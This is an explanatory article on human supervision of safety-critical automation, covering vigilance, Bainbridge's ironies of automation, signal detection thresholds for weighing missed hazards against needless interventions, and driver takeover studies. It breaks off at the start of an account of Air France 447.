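# Human oversight of safety-critical automation: over-reaction, complacency and how to design for both

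## Supervising a machine that seldom fails

Many automated systems run for days or months without trouble but still depend on a person to step in within seconds when they fail. Examples include airliners, power stations, hospital equipment, partly self-driving cars and AI agents that do software work on their own. Research on this role belongs mostly to human factors, a field between psychology and engineering that began in the Second World War and studies how people work with machines. Researchers in the field have long worried that the same person can fail in two opposite ways, by stepping in when nothing is wrong or responding far too forcefully, and by not stepping in when something is wrong.

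In the autumn of 2012 Google lent some of its employees Lexus cars that could drive themselves in a single freeway lane. *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), by Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, describes the trial. The volunteers drove to the freeway, merged, settled into a lane and switched the system on. Google told them that the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention all the time. They signed forms promising to do so and knew they were on camera. In the weeks that followed, one of them turned round at 65 miles an hour to search the back seat for his laptop because he wanted to charge his phone.

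Anyone in that driver's seat is a supervisor, a person who watches an automated system and may stop it, correct it or take control. If the traffic ahead stops, the Lexus does not slow down, and the driver brakes too late or not at all, that is a miss. If the Lexus is already slowing smoothly behind a lorry and would have handled the situation safely, but the driver doesn't trust it and stamps on the brake, that is a needless intervention. An excessive intervention is one that is needed but too strong or abrupt. For example, the car drifts towards the lane line, where a touch on the wheel would be enough, and the driver wrenches it and ends up in the next lane. Over-reaction covers both needless and excessive interventions.

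As far as Waymo's account goes, the man searching the back seat made none of these errors, because nothing went wrong while he was turned away. His fault was complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its real failure rate and the stakes warrant. Complacency makes such a post hard to judge because it does not show up in an accident record until the machine fails. Needless interventions are also hard to count, because once the driver has braked, nobody can see whether the car would have braked on its own.

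### Approving, interrupting and waiting for a call

Designers can give a supervisor three kinds of job, most easily distinguished by what happens if the supervisor does nothing.

In some systems, the supervisor must approve each action beforehand. For example, a coding agent may ask for permission before it deletes a file, and if the person does nothing, the file is kept. A miss here is approving a harmful action, and a needless intervention is refusing a harmless one.

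Alternatively, the machine may act by itself while the supervisor watches and can interrupt at any moment. If the supervisor does nothing, the machine carries on, whether it is right or wrong, and the supervisor has to notice any trouble unaided.

Under the remaining arrangement, the supervisor may do something else until the automation issues a takeover request, a signal that the supervisor must take control. The automation is responsible for detecting trouble, but the supervisor still has to come back, work out what is going on and act in the time that remains. If the automation does not detect a failure, it issues no request.

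Finer scales exist, including a well-known one that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978, which Louw (2017) reprints in *The Human Factors of Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*. For most design decisions, though, the important distinction is between these three jobs.

The usual vocabulary for cars comes from the engineering society SAE International, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels: none (Level 0), driver assistance (1), partial (2), conditional (3), high (4) and full (5). The level applies to whichever feature is switched on, so one car can move between levels during a trip.

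At Levels 2 and 3, the driver does not have to approve each of the car's actions beforehand. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches and intervenes when necessary. The chart that SAE International (2021) published for the public states, "You must constantly supervise these support features", and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* says the driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning". At Level 3, the car does all of the driving in the conditions it was built for, and the driver must take over when the feature requests it.

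These levels describe the job the designer has assigned, not whether anybody is doing it. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on, but who still has the role of driver "even while s/he is neglecting it". Google in effect gave its volunteers the Level 2 job, but at least one of them behaved as though he had the Level 3 job, in a car that was not required to alert him when he needed to take over. Even an alert would not have guaranteed that he took over in time. Waymo cites a government study in which some participants took up to 17 seconds to respond to alerts and take control, long enough to travel more than a quarter of a mile at freeway speed.

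### Mackworth's clock

The first systematic research on monitoring came out of a military failure. British airmen flying over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines, and the longer they flew, the more blips they missed, although they were well trained and motivated. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to learn why in 1943.

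Mackworth built a clock with no marks on its face. *Vigilance* (See, 2014) describes a black pointer that moved 0.3 inch once a second but occasionally moved 0.6 inch instead. The observer had to press a key on seeing this double jump. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) reports twelve double jumps in twenty minutes, or about one step in a hundred. Some observers watched for two hours, some for one, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break in between.

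Detection dropped most steeply from the first half-hour to the second, then declined slowly until the end. Researchers call this fall in the detection of rare signals the vigilance decrement. A break after the first half-hour restored performance completely. In one variant, observers also had to listen for a telephone message, and they detected fewer signals while they waited for it. The message came after an hour and urged them to try harder, and detection then rose sharply. In another variant, observers also watched a display of an aircraft supposedly entering a danger zone, and Mackworth warned them to expect more signals there, but this made no difference to detection.

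Accounts differ on how large the drop was. Shalev calls it drastic, while the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts it at about 10 percent after 30 minutes. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, reviewed 37 vigilance studies and found that nearly all the decline had occurred by about 35 minutes, and that it was small when the observer's eyes did not have to follow a moving or changing signal. He attributed the larger losses with moving signals, including Mackworth's pointer, to tired eyes as well as failing attention. An observer late in a watch therefore performs measurably worse than at the start but still detects many signals.

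Mackworth's experiment may also understate how often supervisors miss failures. His signal came every minute or two, and the National Academies chapter reports that people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are scarcer. A supervisor waiting for something that happens twice a year faces a much rarer signal than anyone has tested with a clock.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Mackworth's observers only had to press a key, but a supervisor may have to take over the machine. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines this role, mainly in process plants but with some examples from cockpits. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable automates everything possible, which leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator must also monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.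 People are poorly equipped for both tasks, partly because of the automation itself.

Operators who mostly monitor lose practice first. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and in very few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. This skill fades without use, especially the feel for how much to do and when, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". When that operator takes over, the process may start to swing, and it will be hard to tell whether the fault or the operator's own corrections are the cause. This part of Bainbridge's paper is about excessive intervention by a veteran, although the paper is usually read as a warning about inattention. Knowledge fades too, and Bainbridge noted that many plants of her day were run by former manual operators and relied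 on what those people had learned, which the next generation could not be expected to know.

The operator also lacks current knowledge of the system. Someone who controls a plant by hand keeps track of what it is doing, what it will do next and what has already been decided. This knowledge takes time to build, and manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it. An operator who has only been monitoring the plant has very little of this knowledge when immediate action is needed.

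Louw tested a related idea in a driving simulator by hiding the road behind fog for short periods while the automation drove, and giving some drivers another task as well. The more removed drivers were from the driving, the later they resumed control in critical events. However, they controlled the car no worse afterwards, and differences in where they looked disappeared within three seconds of the fog lifting. This suggests that losing track of the situation delays drivers' responses more than it worsens them, at least after short absences and on a road, where much of what matters is visible through the windscreen. The finding may not apply to a chemical plant, where operators can see less of what matters directly.

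When an operator has to take over, something is probably wrong with the process, and routine actions will not fix it. The operator therefore needs more skill than average and less to do than average, but automation has left them with less skill and more to do at that moment. The fault may also have grown unnoticed, because an automatic controller that keeps compensating for a failure can hide it until the trend is "beyond control".

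Bainbridge thought the monitoring half of the job was no better. Citing Mackworth, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Her claim is stronger than Mackworth's clock data, in which people's detection got worse but did not stop. Her other objection, that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task," does not depend on attention. If a computer makes a decision faster than a person can, and weighs more factors, no person can check it in real time. A person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and if the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see what that judgement is worth.

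The paper builds its argument from other people's studies and doesn't measure how large each effect is or how fast it sets in. It does conclude that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the most spending on training, a conclusion a budget committee would be unlikely to reach on its own.

### Jumpy at first, inattentive later

Taken with everyday experience, these strands suggest a pattern that many people in the field would recognise. A new supervisor distrusts the machine and grabs the controls at every small irregularity. Some weeks later, having seen it work every time, the same person barely looks. Faceless Bureaucrat's blog post *Humans Are Lazy* (2014) quotes a description of this shift from *MIT Technology Review*'s report on the Google trial: "People go from plausible suspicion to way overconfidence."

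The idea that newcomers over-react and experienced supervisors miss more is really two hypotheses, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The Google trial bears only on the second. In the passage that the blog quotes, people new to the cars paid close attention, and the hand-off between car and driver "was smooth". Nothing in the passage suggests that they were jumpy. Needless intervention is not confined to beginners, either. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless management was present. She gives this as an example of how much skill matters to the people who have it, not of nervousness.

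The story also conflates two timescales, the minutes since the shift began and the weeks since the supervisor first used the machine. Behaviour need not change in the same way over both. Within a single watch, people report fewer signals, both real and mistaken. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, describes a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun in which observers looked at a row of six disks every two seconds and reported any row with one disk slightly larger than the rest. As the session went on, correct reports and false alarms both tended to fall. That looks more like growing reluctance to respond than failing eyesight, a distinction that signal detection theory makes precise.

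From one day to the next, the laboratory results go the other way. The same review describes a 1961 symposium where a participant reported that practice increased correct detections and reduced false ones. Teichner cites two studies in which practice considerably reduced misses, but, having sat through such experiments himself, he suspected that motivation falls with every session. On the road, drivers' monitoring seems to get worse over weeks, as in the Google trial. In a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT, reported in Streetsblog's *Study* (2020), researchers filmed drivers who had been given cars with advanced assistance and saw signs of disengagement once the drivers had grown comfortable with the systems.

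The difference may arise because signals kept appearing in the laboratory. An observer who returns to the clock for a second day gets dozens more double jumps to learn from. A commuter whose car has steered correctly every morning for six weeks has had no practice at catching a failure and has grown used to not needing to. If that is right, the two problems also call for different remedies. Half an hour's rest returned Mackworth's observers to their starting level, but there is no reason to expect rest to change what a driver has come to believe about the car.

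## Weighing a missed hazard against a needless intervention

Researchers can use signal detection theory to tell whether observers such as Baddeley and Colquhoun's are seeing less well or have just become more reluctant to respond. Engineers developed the theory in the early 1950s for electronic signals, and psychologists then applied it to people. It also helps designers decide how much evidence of danger a supervisor should require before stepping in.

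### Two overlapping curves

Signal detection theory assumes that the brain combines uncertain evidence into a single number. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of someone on a foggy street who hears what may be footsteps and half sees what may be a figure. A driver supervising a partly automated car would combine the gap ahead, the closing speed, the brake lights in front and whether their own car has begun to slow into one number, x, the apparent danger.

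Dangerous situations usually produce a higher x than harmless ones. But a lorry braking hard looks alarming even if the car is already slowing for it, and a van stopped far ahead in the lane may look harmless. A graph of how often each value of x occurs would therefore show two humps, with the dangerous situations further to the right and some overlap where even a careful supervisor will sometimes be wrong.

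In the standard version of the theory, both humps are normal (bell-shaped) curves of the same width. Zero on the scale is the average harmless situation, and the unit is one standard deviation, the usual measure of a curve's width. The centre of the dangerous curve then lies at a distance d' (read "d-prime") from zero, and d' is the supervisor's sensitivity. At d' = 0 the supervisor can't tell the two kinds of situation apart at all. At d' = 3 the average dangerous situation looks worse than all but about one in 740 harmless ones. (Doctors use "sensitivity" for something else, the share of sick patients that a test detects.)

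The supervisor also needs a threshold, a value of x above which to intervene. When x is above the threshold, the supervisor catches the hazard if the situation is dangerous and intervenes needlessly if it is harmless. When x is below it, the supervisor either misses a hazard or rightly leaves the machine alone. Lowering the threshold puts more of both humps above it, so the supervisor catches more hazards but also intervenes needlessly more often.

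### Deriving the best threshold

Suppose that a share p of all situations, the base rate, is dangerous. Let M be how much worse a miss is than intervening would have been, and N how much worse a needless intervention is than doing nothing would have been. If the supervisor sees an apparent danger x and thinks the chance of real danger is q, the expected loss is q × M from doing nothing and (1 − q) × N from intervening. Intervening has the lower expected loss when the odds of danger, q/(1 − q), are greater than N/M.

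Those odds come from two things. Before the supervisor looks, they are p/(1 − p). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the height of the dangerous curve at x divided by the height of the harmless curve there. So the supervisor should intervene when the likelihood ratio is greater than

β = [(1 − p)/p] × (N/M)

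For two normal curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at x works out as exp(d'x − d'²/2). Setting this equal to β and taking logarithms gives the best threshold:

x* = d'/2 + ln(β)/d'

The first term is the point halfway between the two centres, where the curves cross. It is the best threshold when β is 1, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. β and the threshold are higher when danger is rare and lower when a miss would do great harm. Both conditions apply to Landy's example of an airport baggage screener, who almost never sees a bomb but must not let one through.

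Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, credit the expression for β to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) and note that commercial weather forecasters had adopted it by the mid-1970s. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the same formula to people who check AI-assisted work for errors.

### Ten hazards in ten thousand situations

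A supervisor with a sensitivity of 3 might face 10,000 situations, 10 of them dangerous. With the threshold at 2, one standard deviation below the centre of the curve for dangerous situations, the supervisor catches 84 percent of the dangers, or about 8. But 2.3 percent of the 9,990 harmless situations also exceed the threshold, so the supervisor intervenes needlessly about 227 times. Raising the threshold to 3 reduces needless interventions to about 13, but the supervisor then catches only 5 dangers.

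Which of these is better depends on the costs. The odds against danger are 999 to 1, so if a miss costs no more than a needless intervention, β is 999, its logarithm is 6.9, and the best threshold is 1.5 + 6.9/3 = 3.8. Costlier misses bring it down:

| Cost of a miss, in needless interventions | Best threshold | Dangers caught, of 10 | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.80 | about 2 | about 1 |
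| 100 | 2.27 | about 8 | about 117 |
| 1,000 | 1.50 | about 9 | about 667 |

When a missed hazard and a needless intervention are equally bad, the ideal supervisor misses eight hazards in ten, because catching more would add more needless interventions than it prevented misses. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless intervention, its severity almost exactly offsets the rarity of hazards, and the threshold for intervening returns to the halfway point.

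Because the formula uses a logarithm, getting the cost ratio wrong by a factor of two shifts the threshold by only 0.23, and so does the same error in the base rate when danger is rare. People may well misplace the threshold by more than that. Landy reports that when experimenters make signals rare or change the payoffs, observers typically move their threshold in the right direction but not far enough to match the formula.

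### A moved threshold or lost sensitivity

Tiredness or a dirty windscreen might lower the same supervisor's sensitivity from 3 to 2. If the threshold stays at 2, the supervisor catches 5 dangers instead of 8 and still intervenes needlessly 227 times.

Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 also cut the number of hazards caught from 8 to 5, but it spared the supervisor more than 200 needless interventions. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind does. Losing sensitivity adds errors without any such benefit. The less sensitive supervisor can catch 8 hazards again only by lowering the threshold to 1, which leads to about 1,585 needless interventions, seven times as many as before.

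An evaluator who knows both error rates can tell whether a supervisor has become worse at recognizing dangers or only more reluctant to act. The evaluator converts the share of dangers caught and the share of harmless situations interrupted into standard deviations on a normal curve, then subtracts the second from the first to get d'. The original supervisor caught 84 percent of dangers and interrupted 2.3 percent of harmless situations, which convert to 1 and −2, so d' is 3. If the supervisor now catches 50 percent and still interrupts 2.3 percent, d' falls to 2, which means recognition has worsened. If the supervisor catches 50 percent but interrupts only 0.13 percent, d' is still 3, so the supervisor recognizes dangers as well as before and has only become more reluctant to act.

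Swets and his co-authors give an example from breast screening. A radiologist who follows up any case with at least a 5 percent chance of cancer might find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flag 20 of every 100 healthy women. With the threshold at 2 percent, the figures might be 95 and 50. The difference comes almost entirely from the threshold, since d' is about 1.7 in the first case and 1.6 in the second.

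A single accuracy score hides all this. In the worked example, a supervisor who sleeps through all 10,000 situations is right 99.9 percent of the time, while the alert one with a threshold of 2 is right 97.7 percent of the time. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, show that even when targets and non-targets are equally common, an observer who responds readily and one who responds reluctantly can both score about 80 percent. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the same criticism of tests of AI decision aids, which usually record how accurate people are and how often they agree with the AI. An aid could change how much evidence its users want before they act without changing either figure.

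The two problems need different remedies. Landy notes that an experimenter can shift observers' thresholds just by asking them to, or by changing the rewards. An employer who reprimands staff for every needless shutdown is probably shifting their thresholds too, even if unintentionally. Sensitivity is harder to improve, because either the evidence or the person's skill in reading it has to get better. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, lists factors that reduce sensitivity, including poor interfaces, gaps in training, and cues that are hidden, delayed or scattered across several systems.

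When sensitivity does improve, the supervisor can use the gain either to miss fewer hazards or to make fewer needless interventions. Swets and colleagues describe a study in which general radiologists read mammograms unaided and, months later, reread them with a checklist of features and a computed probability of cancer. At a threshold where they wrongly flagged 20 percent of the benign cases, the share of cancers they found rose from 67 to 80 percent. Alternatively, they could have kept finding 67 percent of the cancers and reduced the share of benign cases wrongly flagged from 20 to 8 percent.

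Inspectors' sensitivity and their threshold for reporting a hazard can both vary greatly within an organisation without anyone noticing. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and had more than 100 technicians inspect them for cracks with each of two imaging methods. Some technicians passed nearly every sound specimen and others rejected nearly all of them. Sensitivity also varied, mostly between bases, from nearly perfect to little better than guessing. Technicians at the best bases evidently knew something they could have taught the others. Swets and his co-authors found no published evidence that anyone had responded to either result.

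### Why most interventions are needless

With a sensitivity of 3 and a threshold of 2, the supervisor in the worked example intervenes about 235 times, and about 8 of those interventions, or one in 28, are necessary. This low proportion doesn't show that the supervisor is jumpy, because it also depends on how often situations are dangerous. If the same person, with the same threshold, worked in a job where one situation in ten is dangerous, 10,000 situations would produce about 841 necessary interventions and 205 needless ones, so four in five would be justified.

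Improving the supervisor's ability to tell hazards from normal operation helps less than one might hope. If one case in a thousand is a hazard and the supervisor still catches 84 percent of hazards, the supervisor would need a sensitivity (d′) of about 4.1 for half of the interventions to be necessary.

The same arithmetic applies to machines. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, pointed out that collisions are so rare that most warnings will be false, even from a system with a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate. Swets and his co-authors report that aviation officials have asked whether one true alarm in 20 is enough to keep pilots responding quickly. Yet buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high detection rate and said nothing about false alarms. The most extreme case Swets and his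 co-authors cite is a detector of plastic explosives in luggage that would have caught 95 percent of bombs and wrongly flagged 5 percent of bags. It was estimated to give 5 million false alarms for each bomb found, which implies about one bomb in every 95 million bags.

A second check does not always make a positive result reliable. If a company screens its employees for HIV and about 3 in 1,000 carry the virus, an employee who tests positive on both the best screening test and the best confirmatory test has only a 13 percent chance of being infected.

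A threshold that suits one setting may also be badly wrong in another. Manufacturers set the thresholds of early HIV tests for screening donated blood, and nobody changed them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. The groups tested ranged from low-risk blood donors, with about 30 infections per 100,000, to visitors to methadone clinics, with about 45,000. If the consequences of correct and incorrect results were the same for every group, the best β would fall from about 3,000 for the donors to nearly 1 for the clinic visitors. A safety driver faces the same kind of change in how often hazards occur when moving from a training track, where engineers stage one every few minutes, to public roads.

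An evaluator who finds that 27 of a supervisor's last 28 interventions were needless cannot conclude from that alone that the supervisor is at fault. If hazards are rare and missing one does far more harm than intervening needlessly, that ratio may be appropriate.

### Where the curves mislead

These numbers depend heavily on the far ends of the bell curves, where there is the least data. If harmless situations vary 20 percent more widely than the model assumes, a threshold of 3 produces about 62 needless interventions instead of 13. The model is therefore better for comparing two designs than for predicting how many interventions either will produce.

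The curves may also differ in width. If dangerous situations vary much more than harmless ones, the curves cross twice, and Landy shows that the ideal observer then needs two thresholds and should respond to very low readings as well as very high ones. For example, an operator may worry more about a pressure gauge that has not moved for an hour than about one that wobbles. Landy also cites evidence that people's thresholds drift during a session, whereas the formula assumes that they stay fixed.

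A yes-or-no decision cannot represent an excessive intervention, such as wrenching the wheel when a touch would do. Swets and his co-authors suggest an extension with several thresholds for a graded set of actions, which would help. A driver might cover the brake at a low level of apparent danger, ease off the accelerator at a higher one and brake hard only at the highest. The consequences of a needless response differ greatly between these steps, so each can have its own β.

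### Evidence takes time

In practice, evidence keeps arriving after the supervisor's first look, and a supervisor who waits will usually judge better. This trade-off between speed and accuracy appears in nearly every species tested, "from insects to rodents to primates" (Heitz, 2014, *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*). The usual explanation is that a decision maker adds up noisy evidence until the total for one option reaches a bound. Lowering the bound makes decisions faster but less accurate (Standage, Blohm and Dorris, 2014, *On the neural implementation of the speed-accuracy trade-off*).

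Waiting a few seconds can help a driver catch more dangers with little change in the number of needless interventions. If each second brings an independent look at the same scene, averaging the looks reduces the random scatter, and sensitivity grows with the square root of the time. Suppose a driver has a sensitivity of 1.5 after one second, and a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless intervention. At the best threshold, the driver catches about 2 of 10 dangers and intervenes needlessly about 112 times. After four seconds, sensitivity has doubled to 3, and the driver catches nearly 8 of the 10 with about the same number of needless interventions.

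But the four seconds have to fit into the time available before harm occurs. If harm is five seconds away and the driver needs three of them to brake or steer clear, only two are left for deciding. Sensitivity is then about 2.1 and the driver catches about 5. The gain from looking longer may be smaller than this because successive looks are not fully independent (fog, for example, obscures all of them), though a hazard often becomes clearer as it gets closer.

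Waiting also makes the intervention harsher. A car travelling at 30 metres per second towards an obstacle 100 metres away can stop with firm braking, at 4.5 metres per second squared. If the driver waits one second, the car needs 6.4, and after two seconds it needs more than 11, which is more than ordinary tyres can manage. A stop that looks violent on a recording may therefore have been the gentlest one still possible when the driver became sure of the hazard.

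Acting early, on the other hand, can lead to needless interventions. In *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, a master's thesis on collision warnings, Jones observes that earlier alerts are more often unnecessary, partly because sensors make mistakes and partly because many hazards go away by themselves, as when the car ahead turns off or a pedestrian stops at the kerb. Someone who intervenes at the first sign of trouble never learns how many of those hazards would have passed anyway.

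### Disputed costs

The formula requires a ratio of how bad a miss is to how bad a needless intervention is, and people are reluctant to name one. Swets and his co-authors remark that no court has ever said how many safe people it is acceptable to hold in hospital to keep one violent person from being discharged. Every threshold implies a ratio, even if nobody states it. If we run the formula backwards for the worked example, a threshold of 2 makes sense only if a miss is about 220 times as bad as a needless intervention, and a threshold of 3 only if it is about 11 times as bad.

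Experts who state their thresholds can disagree widely. In a 1980s survey of directors of AIDS testing centres, 43 percent would advise a patient against pregnancy once the probability of infection passed 15 percent, while another 30 percent would wait until it reached 95 percent. The lower threshold implies that wrongly staying silent is nearly six times as bad as wrongly giving the advice, whereas the higher one implies that wrongly giving it is 19 times as bad as wrongly staying silent. The two groups' ratios differ by a factor of about 100, though some directors may have misunderstood the probabilities, as Swets and colleagues note.

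They think it is better to state the costs openly, because other people can then criticise and correct them, which they can't do with an intuition. When the separate costs are unknown, a rough ratio is enough. Lynn and Barrett mention a study of eyewitness line-ups that assumed a ratio of 10 to 1. Agreeing on values is still not enough to set a threshold. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) argue that deciding how far social values should affect the evidence scientists demand also requires knowing the base rate. Two managers who care equally about safety may rightly choose different thresholds if hazards are more common at one plant than at the other.

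Part of the dispute is factual, though, and measurement can narrow it. Needless interventions can also do serious harm. A car that stops dead on a motorway may be hit from behind, and an aircraft that circles a busy airport after a false wind-shear alarm can strain air traffic control for hours. Suppose that one in 200 needless emergency stops causes a crash as bad as one that follows a miss. Then a miss is at most 200 times as bad as the average needless stop, whatever value anyone puts on a life. For the supervisor in the worked example, this means the best threshold cannot be much below 2.

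## Why supervisors intervene when they need not, or too hard

Signal detection theory treats a needless intervention as a misjudgement in which a harmless situation looked dangerous enough to act on. Drivers on real roads also step in for reasons that have little to do with danger, often because they don't like how the car is driving.

### Drivers who want to go faster

In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) had Porsche employees commute for a week in cars that controlled their own speed while the driver steered. The system took speed limits from a map and a camera, slowed for bends and roundabouts, and kept its distance from the car ahead. After each intervention, the driver recorded the reason on a phone. The 17 drivers with usable data intervened 3,335 times in 93 hours, or once every 1.7 minutes.

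With every driver weighted equally, 54 percent of the interventions happened because the driver wanted something different from what the system was doing, even though it was working as designed. Another 28 percent were responses to traffic situations outside the system's scope, such as red lights and giving way. Wrong data, such as a misread speed sign or a parked car mistaken for traffic, accounted for 12 percent. The rest were accidental or had no clear reason.

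Few of the interventions drivers made out of preference appear to come from fear. The most common kind was a change of speed on a straight road. In 85 percent of those cases the driver went above the legal limit, usually by raising the set speed with a lever. At roundabouts, drivers asked for more speed about nine times as often as they asked for less. Preferences also varied widely. Six of the 17 drivers made more than 80 percent of the interventions to brake later for a lower speed limit, and most of the others seemed content with when the car braked.

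Professional driving assessors gave a more public-spirited reason for the same behaviour. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026), in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, studied eight Dutch assessors, whose job includes training driving examiners. Each sat in the back of a Renault with a dummy steering wheel and a live video of the road ahead, while a hidden professional drove. The researchers told them they were using a simulated Level 3 system for traffic jams and did not have to watch the road. In just under ten hours, the assessors received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent takeover requests, and they also took control 43 times without any request.

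Several assessors said they intervened because the car was too slow or left such a large gap that it would annoy other drivers. Some of the 43 interventions were necessary, because the system could not follow the route and the assessors had to take over for motorway exits. The count also depended on who ran the session, since some experimenters let awkward situations develop for longer before issuing a request. Bazilinskyy and colleagues propose that driving tests should check whether candidates take over voluntarily when the automation holds up traffic. An examiner may therefore want to see an intervention that safety does not require. A designer who finds many such interventions should probably look at the car's driving style before retraining the drivers.

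### Not knowing what the car has detected

Fear plays a larger part in a simulator experiment at the Japan Automobile Research Institute (Muslim, Abe and colleagues, 2024, *What Makes Conditional Automation Drivers Decide to Intervene?*). The 23 participants were researchers at the institute with at least three years' experience in automotive engineering, human factors or a related field. They sat in a simulated Level 3 car on a two-lane street where a stopped vehicle blocked their lane. If the opposite lane was clear for about 400 metres, the car overtook without stopping. Otherwise it stopped and waited for a gap.

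The car could handle all twelve versions of this scene safely, so no intervention was necessary, but the researchers did not tell participants this. They said only that the system would never issue a takeover request and that participants could intervene if they felt unsafe or disagreed with it. Participants intervened in 57 of 276 overtakes, about one in five, and said they had wanted to in another 108.

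How often participants intervened depended heavily on the traffic in the opposite lane. They intervened in 8 of 92 overtakes when nothing was coming, 15 of 92 when cars were passing every three seconds, and 34 of 92 when the next oncoming car was still about 266 metres away. Many said they doubted whether the system could detect a car at that distance. Most of those who intervened, or wanted to, had expected the car to overtake, so they knew what it could do in general but not what it had detected this time. The dashboard displayed surrounding traffic, but some participants complained that it did not show oncoming vehicles.

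Muslim and colleagues conclude that drivers intervened because the automation seemed unsafe. Impatience could also explain some of the results. When the oncoming car was far away, the automated car stopped and waited, and drivers who could see a long clear stretch of road may have just wanted to go. Some participants called the system too slow or too cautious, and people overtook significantly faster than the automation only when the oncoming car was far away.

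The participants' average trust rating rose from 3.69 to 4.56 during the session, but this doesn't show that low initial trust, the usual explanation for needless intervention, caused the interventions. The average includes both those who intervened and those who did not.

Supervisors may also step in to avoid blame. If the driver does nothing and the car hits something, the failure to act is obvious to everyone, but a needless stop usually goes undetected unless engineers replay the scene in simulation. A miss is then worse for the driver than for everyone else, which lowers the driver's threshold for intervening below the level that is best for safety. Reprimands for needless shutdowns have the opposite effect. Muslim and colleagues mention legal worries as a possible motive, but neither their experiment nor the Porsche study measured how much blame matters.

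### Late braking and sudden handovers

Most everyday takeovers are gentle. In *Takeover Context Matters*, Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023) analysed 739 takeovers by 16 men driving either a Cadillac with Super Cruise or a Tesla with Autopilot, both Level 2 systems. They grouped the takeovers by how the car moved in the ten seconds after the driver took over. In 467 (63 percent), the car was travelling at about 63 miles an hour and the driver braked and steered only slightly.

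In another 171 takeovers, the driver braked noticeably. The Cadillac drivers braked hardest, at up to 4.85 metres per second squared, slightly harder than the firm stop in the earlier example of an obstacle 100 metres away. Drivers in this group were often about to leave the highway or meet slow traffic. Among those who took an exit, the hard brakers reached it about 15 seconds after taking over, compared with 30 seconds for the gentle group. That looks more like a late takeover than panic. The remaining 100 takeovers happened at low speed, usually close behind another vehicle, and involved strong acceleration or large steering movements.

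In these cases the drivers chose when to take over. A sudden handover is harder, because the driver starts without a feel for the controls and may have to act before understanding the problem. Simulator studies have found that after a period of automation, people respond later and avoid obstacles more aggressively, and longer periods seem to make this worse. In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues tested whether the same happens in a real car by having 17 drivers approach a road-work zone on a test track. Drivers on test tracks seem to cope better than the simulator results suggest. If the request comes before the hazard is visible, they drive about as well as after a long period of manual driving, at least when the automation has been on for less than 15 minutes. Louw's fog experiment also found late responses without worse control.

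Startle, an involuntary reaction to something sudden and intense, can make the response harsher. The muscles tense, and the person may act before working out what has happened. One of the Dutch assessors said the red takeover signal "triggers a sort of alarm system in your body". He had reached for the buttons automatically, though he was perhaps not fully prepared to take control. Others took over and then searched for a cause they could not see, and one of them wondered what he was doing wrong.

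People also tend to handle the first failure of an automated system worse than later ones, which researchers call the first-failure effect. Before the first failure, a supervisor may know in theory that the machine can fail but has no experience of it, and afterwards the supervisor expects another. Experiments that average each person's performance over ten takeovers can understate the effect, because nine of the ten come after the first. Outside the laboratory, a supervisor may face only one serious failure in a career.

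*Prior Familiarization With Takeover Requests Affects Drivers’ Takeover Performance and Automation Trust* (Hergeth, Lorenz and Krems, 2017) compared four groups of drivers in a simulator. One group got no introduction to takeover requests, one read a description, one experienced a request, and one did both. All four groups then faced two takeover situations. Preparation improved performance more in the first situation than in the second, by which time even the unprepared group had experienced a request. The unprepared group also trusted the automation most, both before and after using it. Many other takeover studies begin with a practice request, so they may have removed the effect of being unprepared before they could measure it.

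### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot and automatic thrust switched off, and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

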